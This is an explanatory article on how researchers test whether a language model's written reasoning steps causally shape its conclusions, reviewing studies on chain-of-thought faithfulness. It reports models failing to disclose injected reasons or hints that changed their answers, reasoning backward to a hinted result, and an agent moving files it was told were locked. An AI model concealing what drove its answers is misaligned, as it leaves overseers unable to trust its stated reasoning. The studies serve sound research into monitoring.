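# Testing whether a language model's stated claims influence its later reasoning

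## What does it mean for a stated claim to feed later reasoning?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Current models often write out intermediate steps before answering a question, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), John Pavlus describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. A model may not have used an earlier sentence in its chain of thought to reach a later conclusion, even when the text presents the conclusion as following from that sentence. To test whether it did, researchers edit the sentence, alter the question, or measure and change the numbers inside the network, and then observe what happens to the conclusion.

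A user asks a model whether a traveller whose train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes can catch a 15:40 connection. The model writes "it arrives at 15:45" and then writes that the traveller will miss the connection. The sentence about the arrival is a stated claim, a proposition the model has written before the step under test. The sentence about the connection is the later inference, which the claim appears to support. Both sentences are correct, and the model may have used the first to reach the second. It could also have reached the conclusion some other way and written the arrival time alongside it.

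### How a model reads its own text

A model processes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. It writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. The program then adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this running total, called the residual stream. One part of each layer works on a single token's numbers, while another part, attention, brings in information from other tokens. Attention computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key at that position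 and each earlier one. It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, then adds information from those positions in proportion to their weights. A mask blocks later positions, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens (Halverson, 2026, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*).

Once the model has written "15:45", that text becomes part of its input, just as the user's words are. When the model writes its verdict, it can attend to both this arrival time and the 14:10, 95 and 15:40 in the question. The architecture doesn't force it to prefer either source.

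Writing the time down might still help. Beckmann and Queloz note that attention at a given layer can retrieve only what earlier positions hold at that same layer. If the network works out 15:45 only in its upper layers, the lower layers at later positions cannot access the result. If the model writes the result as a token, it enters at the first layer, and every layer can use it. Halverson notes that one pass through the network allows a fixed number of serial steps, and that a model gets more steps by emitting intermediate tokens and reading them back. Without those extra steps, some long calculations are impossible. A capable model may not need this help to add 95 minutes to 14:10.

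### Three routes to the same conclusion

The model could reach its verdict on the connection in at least three ways. In *reading*, it attends to its own sentence and compares 15:45 with 15:40. In *recomputation*, it calculates the arrival time again from the departure time and the duration, without using its sentence. With a *common source*, it forms an internal result before writing either sentence, perhaps the arrival time or the verdict itself, and that result shapes the claim and the conclusion separately.

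A causal graph keeps these apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* describes such models as predicting how a system behaves under interventions, which is the use they have here. Write Q for the question, Z for the internal state that the network forms before the claim, S for the written claim and Y for the conclusion. One arrow runs from Q to Z, and another from Z to S, because the state produces the sentence. Three more arrows point at Y:

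- S to Y is reading.
- Q to Y is recomputation.
- Z to Y is the common source at work.

When the model reads its claim S, the claim is a mediator, meaning that the question Q affects the conclusion Y through it. The arrows that run straight from Q or Z to Y bypass the claim.

The graph simplifies what happens in the network. Attention may copy the arrival time at an early layer to a later word that seems unrelated to it. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) measures reliance on a chain of thought by altering activations at its tokens, and warns that the score can fall to nearly zero at later layers even though the text had an effect at earlier ones. An apparent bypass at one layer may therefore mean only that the model has already read the text at earlier layers.

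At least some models have internal results of the kind Z stands for. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal representation of Texas, which the model had not written down. When they replaced it with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Finding a value inside a network is weaker evidence than showing that replacing it changes the answer. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) could read an intermediate value with an accuracy of 0.64 before the chain of thought began. But in a check of 40 pairs, replacing the state at the positions tested, from layer 12 on, never changed the value the model later wrote. The chain restated the equation for that value, so the model could work it out again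 as it wrote.

### Changing the claim while the question stays put

Watching the model is not enough to tell the routes apart. Over many timetable questions, late arrivals in the text will go with missed connections whichever arrows are active, because the question influences both. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) makes the general point that a common cause can make the average outcome among cases where a variable happens to take some value differ from the average outcome when someone sets it to that value.

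Setting the value is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a process with the rest held fixed. The usual notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), do(X = x) means replacing whatever normally determines X with the constant x and leaving the rest of the causal model unchanged. In the train example, do(S = s′) means that the experimenter stops the language model at "it arrives at", inserts a time s′, and lets the model continue. If 15:30 replaces 15:45, the written claim implies that the traveller catches the connection with ten minutes to spare.

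The effect of the claim is then a difference between two probabilities, with the question the same in both:

effect = P(Y = miss | Q, do(S = 15:45)) − P(Y = miss | Q, do(S = 15:30))

Holding Q fixed keeps the activations at positions before the claim identical in the two runs, because they depend only on the text up to those positions. Z therefore stays the same, and any systematic difference in the verdict must have come through the edited sentence. If Z held 15:45 before the edit, it still does, so the model's internal result now disagrees with the written one.

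Suppose we sample 100 continuations with 15:45 in place and 100 with 15:30. The model writes that the traveller will miss the connection in all of the first set and in 30 of the second, so the effect is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The effect would be near 1 if the model relied only on reading the stated time, and near 0 if it bypassed the stated time completely. An effect of 0 would not show whether the bypass was due to recomputation or a common source, because the model would stick to its verdict under either. Telling them apart requires changing the question or examining the activations.

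P(miss) can also drop for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the new time. The model might flag 15:30 as an error, or become incoherent and answer something else. Either would count as an effect of the edit, but an effect is content-specific only if the conclusion changes to the one that the altered claim implies. An experimenter can test for this by trying several arrival times and asking for the margin as well as the verdict.

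| Written arrival | Conclusion if the model reads the claim | Conclusion if it bypasses the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 15:45 (original) | missed by 5 minutes | missed by 5 minutes |
| 15:50 | missed by 10 minutes | missed by 5 minutes |
| 15:35 | caught with 5 minutes to spare | missed by 5 minutes |
| 15:30 | caught with 10 minutes to spare | missed by 5 minutes |

The 15:50 row is a control. If that edit makes the model abandon "miss" about as often as the 15:30 edit does, the disturbance from editing, rather than the content of the claim, is causing the change.

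In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew a similar graph for the instruction, the chain of thought and the answer, and ran interventions on several models, including the now very old GPT-3.5. When they randomly replaced digits in GPT-3.5's written working on grade-school word problems, accuracy fell from 74% to about 2%. On additions of long numbers, the same change barely lowered accuracy (78% to 76%), while a remark in the instruction suggesting a wrong answer cut it to 23%. The model seems to have relied on its working in the first task but not in the second, which is good evidence that the graph depends on both the model and the task. But any kind of error lowers accuracy, so the fall to 2% proves that the corrupted digits mattered without showing how often the wrong answers were the ones those digits implied.

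### Influence, truth, consistency and faithfulness

Causal influence is easy to confuse with other qualities of an argument, such as truth. The false claim "it arrives at 15:30" may decide a model's verdict, while the true claim "it arrives at 15:45" may have no effect. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares how strongly a model's predictions depend on its earlier steps with how strongly they should, given what those steps mean. On mathematical and multi-hop tasks, the mismatch between the two was only weakly or inconsistently associated with whether the answer was correct. A right answer is therefore poor evidence that the model used its steps as written.

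We learn little more from self-consistency, meaning agreement between claim and conclusion, because 15:45 agrees with a missed connection on all three routes. Disagreement is more informative. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, adds a hypotenuse of 13 to the other two sides. The model did not get the 13 by simply reading the 16.

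Faithfulness requires more than influence on later reasoning. It is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer, though studies measure it in different ways. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer, but a causal chain can still be unfaithful if it leaves out other things that mattered. Anthropic's researchers found a clear case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. In the train example, a user could remark that the connection looks hopeless, and the model could then settle on an arrival time that makes it so. Editing that time might well change the verdict, so the claim has real influence, even though the verdict came from the user's remark.

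Influence also comes in degrees. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) splits the effect of a hint into an indirect part, which passes through the written reasoning, and a direct part, which bypasses it. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the indirect part was clearly above zero on two question-answering datasets and larger than the direct part in several of the paper's comparisons. The balance varied by hint, with the direct effect usually larger for "Metadata" and the indirect effect generally larger for "Black Squares". These results are evidence against the view that written reasoning must be either the full explanation of an answer or irrelevant to it. They do not show which sentence carried the influence, because they measure the effect of the whole chain of thought.

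The 0.7 in the train example measures how far the verdict shifts between two particular arrival times. It does not mean that 70% of the reasoning went through the sentence. Even an effect of 1 would not show that the model believes the train arrives at 15:45, if belief means that the claim also shapes its inferences in other contexts.

### When either route would have been enough

Suppose that an experimenter deletes the arrival time altogether and the model still concludes that the traveller misses the connection. The deleted sentence may still have contributed to the original conclusion. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why with a stock example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same time, and it shatters. If either rock were taken away, the other would still break the bottle, so a test that removes one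 rock at a time would wrongly conclude that neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) records the standard usage, in which the term refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. In the related case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it had she missed.

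In the example of the traveller's connection, the model can use either route. It recomputes the result if we delete the sentence, and relies on the sentence if we instead delete "95 minutes" from the question. Each deletion makes the route it removes look unnecessary, so an experimenter who tried only one would be misled.

Replacing the arrival time with 15:30 is a better test than deleting it, because the written claim and the question then point to opposite verdicts. The result shows which source the model follows when the two conflict, but a model that normally relies on its sentence might go back to the question only because of the conflict. Mueller advises researchers who study network components to test in both directions, switching a suspected cause on where it was absent as well as off where it was present. For the train, that could mean supplying the arrival time in a version of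 the question that omits the duration. A correct verdict there would show that the model can use such a sentence, but not that it did so originally.

It is unclear how common the problem is. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in language models, where backup components take over when others are disabled, but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large models. When several contributions to the same result add up, as they often do, each has a measurable effect.

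### What depends on the answer

Whether a model uses its stated claims matters most clearly when someone corrects one. Suppose the traveller knows of a faster service, changes 15:45 to 15:30 in the model's working and asks it to continue. If the model's later reasoning depends on the stated arrival time, its verdict changes. If not, the model still concludes that the traveller will miss the connection, even though the working now has the train arriving ten minutes before the connection leaves. A reviewer who checks the working line by line has a similar problem, because verifying a sentence supports the conclusion only as far as the conclusion depends on that sentence. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) asks researchers who cite reasoning traces as evidence to test and report whether the traces represent the model's decision process.

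Reading a model's reasoning carefully is a poor substitute for testing which sentences influence later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from the reasoning of two models and recorded which deletions changed the meaning of a given later sentence. They then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence out of four. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and an earlier sentence gave the same distance. Deleting that earlier sentence made no difference, but when "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was deleted, the model began to plan its next step instead of restating the distance. Deleting the earlier statement of the distance may have had no effect partly because the original problem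 also gave it.

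## What happens when the written claim is changed?

An experimenter can rewrite a stated claim, such as the train's arrival time, and see whether the model's conclusion changes to match. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model the question, and record its reasoning and conclusion.
2. Choose one claim, write an altered version, and work out which conclusion the altered version implies.
3. Put the altered version in place of the original and delete everything the model wrote after it.
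4. Leave the question unchanged and let the model continue from the altered claim.
5. Compare the new conclusion with the original one and with the implied one.

Step 3 deletes the later text because it often repeats the claim or states its consequence. If "so the traveller misses the connection" stayed, the model could just repeat it.

### Where the method came from

The method goes back largely to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took a 175-billion-parameter model, now very old, sampled 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice datasets, and altered the chains in four ways:

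- **Truncation:** they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer straight away.
- **Inserted mistakes:** a second model rewrote one sentence with an error in it, and the original model continued from there.
- **Paraphrase:** a model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the chain.
- **Filler text:** rows of dots replaced the whole chain.

Cutting the chain of thought short or inserting mistakes into it tests whether the model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning. Replacing the chain with dots tests whether it helps only because extra tokens give the network more computation, and paraphrasing it tests whether its exact wording carries hidden information. The dots did not improve accuracy and the paraphrases barely changed it, so neither extra computation alone nor hidden information seemed to explain why chains of thought helped this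 model.

The effect of inserted mistakes varied widely between datasets. Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original chain remained, and measured the area above the curve. The area is 0 if the answer never changes and grows as the answer depends more on the chain. For inserted mistakes, it was 0.52 on algebra problems and 0.07 on easy science questions. The model got 96% of those science questions right with or without a chain, so the chain was mostly unnecessary.

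One of their examples shows a weakness in the scoring, which measures only whether the answer changed. In the question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly answered 7.2%. After the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, it calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly nearer. The written reasoning uses the altered number to reach 6%, but the score would have been the same if the edit had confused the model into picking another option at random. Some later tests use the same kind of scoring. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses a version of the filler test that replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes at all.

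### Edits with only one correct outcome

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a conclusion changes in the right way by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the model's written intermediate work into a decision. In RiceChem, a chemistry grading benchmark, the model marks each item of a rubric true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. A program can therefore compute the correct grade for any edited rubric, so nobody has to judge whether the new conclusion fits. The other three benchmarks work similarly. In AVeriTeC, yes-or-no answers to sub-questions determine the verdict on a factual claim. In TabFact, a query over a table determines whether a statement is true. In CRUXEval, a line-by-line trace of a short Python function determines what the function returns.

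Write *m* for the intermediate work, *y* for the model's decision and C for the fixed rule, so that C(*m*) is the decision the work implies. After the edit these become *m\** and *y\**. The paper defines two scores over N cases:

F_ID = (number of cases where C(*m*) = *y*) / N

F_Strong = (number of cases where C(*m*) = *y* and also C(*m\**) = *y\**) / N

F_ID ("ID" stands for "in-distribution") measures self-consistency before any edit. F_Strong also requires the model to reach the decision that the edited claim implies. The gap between them is the share of cases in which the model looked consistent before the edit but did not follow it.

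Of the four rubrics in the table, the first two are real outputs from Qwen-3 8B, and the last two are invented to complete the sum.

| Items marked true | Grade given | True items after the edit | New grade | Counts towards F_ID | Counts towards F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | no | no |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | yes | no |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |

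Here F_ID is 3/4, F_Strong is 2/4 and the gap is 25 percentage points. But the new grade also matches the edited rubric in three of the four cases, so the edits did not make the model less consistent overall. Because F_Strong requires two successes in the same case, a model that sometimes miscounts will show a gap even if it relies on the rubric every time.

Across 12 models with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters, Somov and colleagues report average gaps of about 18 to 23 points on three of the four benchmarks, with a smaller gap on TabFact. Simple agreement, averaged over the same models, fell after the edit by only about 6 points on RiceChem, compared with about 15 on AVeriTeC and 16 on CRUXEval, and rose by about 19 on TabFact. Much of the RiceChem gap therefore seems to come from unreliable counting.

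Qwen3-235B, the largest model, usually didn't follow edits to code traces, and unreliable counting can't explain this. Its F_ID was 0.74, its F_Strong was 0.16, and its agreement after the edit, taken alone, was 0.17. A typical edit changes "y = 4" to "y = 7" in the trace of a function that returns twice y, so the answer should change from 8 to 14. The same model followed edited rubrics 83% of the time. The difference is probably because the question still contains the code and its input, so a capable model can work out the answer again from them. Grades are harder to work out independently. Without a rubric to fill in, the models gave the right grade only 27% of the time on average.

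Most models also followed edits that corrupted correct work more often than edits that repaired faulty work, especially on RiceChem and TabFact. Somov and colleagues conclude that disrupting an answer is easier than repairing one. I would be cautious about that conclusion, because the two kinds of edit apply to different cases.

 

Repairs are possible only where the model's own work was wrong, and those cases are probably harder. A repair may also change several entries at once.

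### When the conclusion stays the same

If the conclusion doesn't change, the model may have bypassed the claim. It may also have tried to use the altered claim but failed to work out what followed from it, or noticed that the claim conflicts with the question and reasonably rejected it. For example, if the question describes a train that leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes, and the altered claim says it arrives at 15:30, a careful model should reject the claim because the correct arrival time is 15:45.

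Somov and colleagues tried to remove the second explanation by giving models a tool that applies the rule for them. The model only had to pass its rubric, query or trace to the tool, whose output then counted as the decision. In most combinations of model and benchmark, the gap fell below 3 points. They take this as evidence that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, though on code traces they think the tool blocked a shortcut that capable models had been taking. The tool is a good remedy for someone who wants edits to take effect, but the result is weaker evidence about what caused the gap. Passing the edited text to a tool requires only copying, so the result shows that the model can repeat the altered claim but not that it would have reasoned from it.

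Tests with stronger instructions provide evidence about the third explanation. The researchers told models that someone might have altered the intermediate work and that they should treat that work as the "ultimate truth". On AVeriTeC, this raised F_Strong for Qwen-3 32B from 0.50 to 0.76, so its earlier resistance probably depended partly on which source it trusted. But the same instructions lowered Qwen-3 8B's score on that benchmark from 0.31 to 0.21, and Qwen3-235B stayed at about 0.15 on code traces.

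Training had larger effects on some tasks. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make one more likely than the other. The preferred response followed the edited work, and the other kept the original answer. F_Strong for Qwen-3 8B rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem and from 0.30 to 0.37 on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC, the model became much more self-consistent (F_ID rose from 0.72 to 0.93) but no more responsive to edits (F_Strong stayed at about 0.3).

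Another approach is to read what the model writes after the edit. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in correct chains of thought from Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, and sorted 21,238 continuations into three groups. In silent bypass, the model continues the original reasoning without mentioning the error. In self-correction, it points out the error and recovers. In error propagation, it follows the altered step to a wrong answer. Error propagation occurred in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school word problems, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The 3.9% figure contrasts with the collapse that Bao and colleagues saw when they corrupted GPT-3.5's working on similar problems. Gemma is a newer model, had only one wrong step to deal with, and could redo the arithmetic as it continued.

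Silent bypass proved hard to separate from self-correction. Jia and Mu used another language model to sort the continuations. Among continuations without error propagation, the share it labeled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how they worded its instructions. Two human annotators with a shared definition agreed on 97.4% of a sample of 500, so people can make the distinction consistently. They also found that the original labels overcounted self-correction. The distinction depends on the definition, because a model that redoes a sum with the right number without saying so could count as doing either.

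### Recovery from altered steps

Models trained to write long chains of thought are especially good at recovering from changes to them. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine such models on 600 competition mathematics problems and smaller sets of science and logic problems. The researchers altered each chain at five points and in seven ways, including a false mathematical fact, a wrong step, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia, then sampled eight continuations from each altered chain. In most conditions, a majority of the eight reached the right answer on nearly every problem. The smallest model did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones.

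The models often recovered by expressing doubt. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times that number. The researchers inserted a false rule that the difference is always 10, and the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem statement. About 15% of sentences in unaltered chains expressed doubt, but the share jumped after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding the word "Wait" after an alteration improved recovery, by about 20 points when the researchers had inserted the start of an unrelated chain early on.

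These recoveries do not show that the models ignored their written steps. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models could already solve, so each model had a good chance of solving them again from the question. A model that finds and corrects an error has also taken the written step into account, yet the 2023 scoring would treat its unchanged answer as a sign that it wrote the reasoning after settling on an answer. The final answer can also hide a lot of extra reasoning. Inserting the Wikipedia text lengthened the remaining reasoning by more than 50% in every model, and by more than 600% in two of them.

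Paraphrasing gave a different result than it did in 2023. Rewording the chain without changing its meaning reduced expressions of doubt to less than 8% of sentences and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration. Early paraphrases also shortened the reasoning by about 60% in most of the models compared. The rewording seems to have removed the hedges that prompt these models to check their reasoning. An edit can therefore affect the conclusion through its style as well as its content. A model may also detect that the text is not its own, which is one reason some researchers resample a sentence from the model instead of writing a replacement.

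### Injected decisions

Reasoning models resist inserted text much less when the question does not contradict it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Thought Injection in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that models almost always include. They then added to the model's private reasoning a decision to leave that item out. One version gave a hostile reason ("I must avoid Einstein because HE IS A HUMAN"), and the other gave a plausible one, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Three models produced 45,000 responses in total, with 100 samples per request in each condition.

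Afterwards the researchers asked the model why the item was missing. They counted a response as disclosure only if it gave the injected reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Item listed, no injection | Item listed, hostile reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Disclosed, hostile reason | Disclosed, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
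| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The injected text clearly changed the answers. When asked about the omission, the models usually gave another explanation, such as wanting a variety of fields. The follow-up question was asked in all 30,000 injected runs, including those in which the item still appeared, so the rates probably understate disclosure, particularly for DeepSeek-R1. Even so, the models rarely disclosed the hostile reason, and asking a model what influenced it is a poor substitute for an intervention.

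It is less clear that the models reasoned from the injected text. Each injection stated a decision and a reason for it, so the model could carry out the decision without drawing any inference. The two Qwen models left the item out about as often whichever reason the injection gave, which suggests that the decision mattered more than the reason.

### Inference or copying?

The same worry applies to many positive results. If an altered claim contains the answer, or nearly does, a model can copy the words without working out what the claim implies. For this reason, Lanham and colleagues (2023) paraphrased only the beginnings of chains of thought. The endings usually stated the answer, so a model that read a full paraphrase would simply repeat it.

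Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much this matters. Models read a completed solution to a grade-school word problem, ending in a line such as "The answer is 24", and then gave their own answer. Garcia separately varied whether the reasoning and the final line were correct. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Reasoning | Final line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
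|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 100% | 100% |
| wrong | correct | 95% | 99% |
| correct | wrong | 40% | 35% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 5% |

When the final line was correct, wrong reasoning made almost no difference. In a related test on Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 76 points when the solution included the answer line, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. An experimenter who ran only the first version might conclude that the crucial reasoning happens near the end.

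Removing the final line also distorted the answers. When Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers. Larger models also seem to copy less. Given correct reasoning and a wrong final line, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, gave the wrong answer from that line 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. As controls, Garcia recommends asking the question without any reasoning, checking where the text states the answer, and corrupting every part of the chain instead of only the end.

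The five-step procedure deletes the text after the edit, including any answer line, whereas Garcia's models read finished solutions. A model can still copy the answer if the edit itself names one. Some of Jia and Mu's edits did, for example by asserting that the answer is clearly option B. They found that distinctive words from the edited step reappeared more often when the model went wrong, but either copying or inference would produce that pattern. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a driving model incorrect reasoning while leaving its camera images unchanged. Its navigation score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. The fall shows that the reasoning mattered, but not whether the wrong decisions were the ones that the false reasoning implied.

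The best answer to the objection is a test in which the edit does not contain the conclusion it implies. For example, an edited rubric with six true items does not contain the number 6, and "it arrives at 15:30" does not mention the ten minutes to spare. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built longer cases of this kind. They had Qwen3-4B follow two to six links through a list of facts about made-up names and write down the name it reached at each step. They then replaced one of these names with another, from which the remaining links led to a different final name. The model reached that predicted name after 88.2% of 873 edits. Edits to the last step stated the answer, but there were at most 224 of these, one for each chain. Even if the model copied the answer in all of them, it reached the predicted name after at least 84% of the other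 edits. In this simple task, then, the model usually reasoned from the altered claim. It reached the predicted name less often, 76.9% of the time, when the researchers replaced the activations at the step and left its text unchanged.

In more realistic tasks, editing a single fact may have little effect because the plan based on it remains. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied agents, which are language models that issue commands, in a small file system where they must not move locked files. The researchers prepared pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning written for each. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file with its own reasoning, but moved it in 43 of 114 cases with the reasoning written for the history in which the file was unlocked. When the researchers edited only the explicit statements about the lock,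 the action changed in just one case. The agent appears to have followed the reasoning's conclusion about what to do, which the edit left intact.

Another of their experiments used the agent's own outdated notes instead of inserted false text. The agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later event locked it. When it had to act without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its earlier notes in the prompt and in 10 of 75 without them. The outdated notes evidently influenced its actions, but they could also contain plans, so the statements about locks may not account for all of the extra moves.

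## What can be learned by changing the question instead?

Editing a claim makes the model continue from words it did not write. An experimenter can avoid this by changing a fact in the question and letting the model write all the reasoning itself. Researchers call the altered question a counterfactual prompt. In the train example, the experimenter moves the departure from 14:10 to 13:50, keeps the 95-minute journey and the 15:40 connection, and samples new responses. The train now arrives at 15:25, 15 minutes before the connection, so the claim and the verdict should both change.

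Suppose that both do change in every sample. The departure time can affect the verdict through reading, recomputation or a common source, and the comparison measures their combined effect, known as the total effect:

total effect = P(Y = miss | departs 14:10) − P(Y = miss | departs 13:50)

This difference is 1 − 0 = 1 whether the model relies entirely on its claim or never uses it, so changing the departure time cannot isolate the part of the effect that passes through the claim.

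We learn more when the verdict doesn't match the claim. If the model repeatedly writes "15:25" but still concludes that the traveller misses the 15:40 connection, it is either not using the claim or comparing the times wrongly. Moving the connection from 15:40 to 15:50 is also useful, because it should change the verdict but not the arrival time of 15:45. If the stated arrival time changes too, the model may be fitting its claim to a verdict it has already reached.

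Counterfactual prompts are better suited to testing whether a factor the model calls decisive changes its behaviour, and to finding factors that changed its behaviour but that it did not mention.

### Testing the reasons a model gives

If a model writes that the traveller misses the connection because the journey is so long, then cutting the journey to 60 minutes should reverse the verdict. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, in which the experimenter changes the factors that the model described as decisive and checks whether the new answer is the one its reasoning implies. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. If it changes, the reason correctly predicted the model's behaviour, but the model may still not have used the sentence stating that reason.

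Counterfactual simulation turns this into a general score. A second model, the simulator, receives the original question and the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts how the first model will answer an altered question. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) also run a simulator that receives the original answer but not the reasoning. The difference in accuracy between the two simulators measures how much the reasoning helps predict the first model's answers.

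Hase and Potts used the simulator's success as a training signal. In one set of experiments, the original question contained a cue, such as the user's opinion or a leaked answer key, and the altered question left it out. When the model's reasoning misled the simulator, the model rewrote that reasoning to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. One test used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The simulator's detection rate for cue-influenced answers rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

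In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a donut that her husband was saving for breakfast, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model answered "no", arguing that the offence was minor. After training, it argued for "yes", wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and answered "no". The later reasoning is much more informative because a reader can predict from it that the model would answer "yes" without the user's remark. But the remark could have produced the admission and the answer separately. An experimenter would have to edit the admission to find out whether it affected the answer.

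The training generalized to new cues, but much less well to cues that argued against an option. On a score that combines detections and false alarms, Qwen3-235B improved from 34% to 72% for persuading cues but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading ones. Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. On the sentence task, the reasoning's contribution to the simulator's accuracy rose from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. On two of the other datasets, predictions improved only because the answers became easier to predict without the reasoning. Training on cues did not help with these general changes, so the models seem to have learned mainly to report a particular kind of influence.

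Pres and colleagues propose making self-consistency a general training goal. Their scoring function φ compares a model's outputs on related questions, giving 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. In one version, training maximizes

ordinary objective + λ × average φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts. They argue that checking whether two answers agree is often easier than producing a correct one, and often requires no answer key. They also warn that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to say anything useful, which is why they keep the ordinary objective. But the score rewards agreement however the model achieves it. A model that produces matching claims and conclusions from a common source would score as well as one that reads its claims.

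### Finding causes that the reasoning leaves out

Hint tests look for influences that a model does not mention. The experimenter adds a hint to the question, selects the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as patterns in the positions of the example answers, and found that these shifted models' answers without being mentioned in the models' reasoning.

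In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer, and another was fake metadata containing the answer. When they used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

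Young ran similar tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation. The rate also varied widely with the type of hint. Models acknowledged a supposed earlier answer of their own 35.5% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and an answer key obtained without authorization 79.4% of the time.

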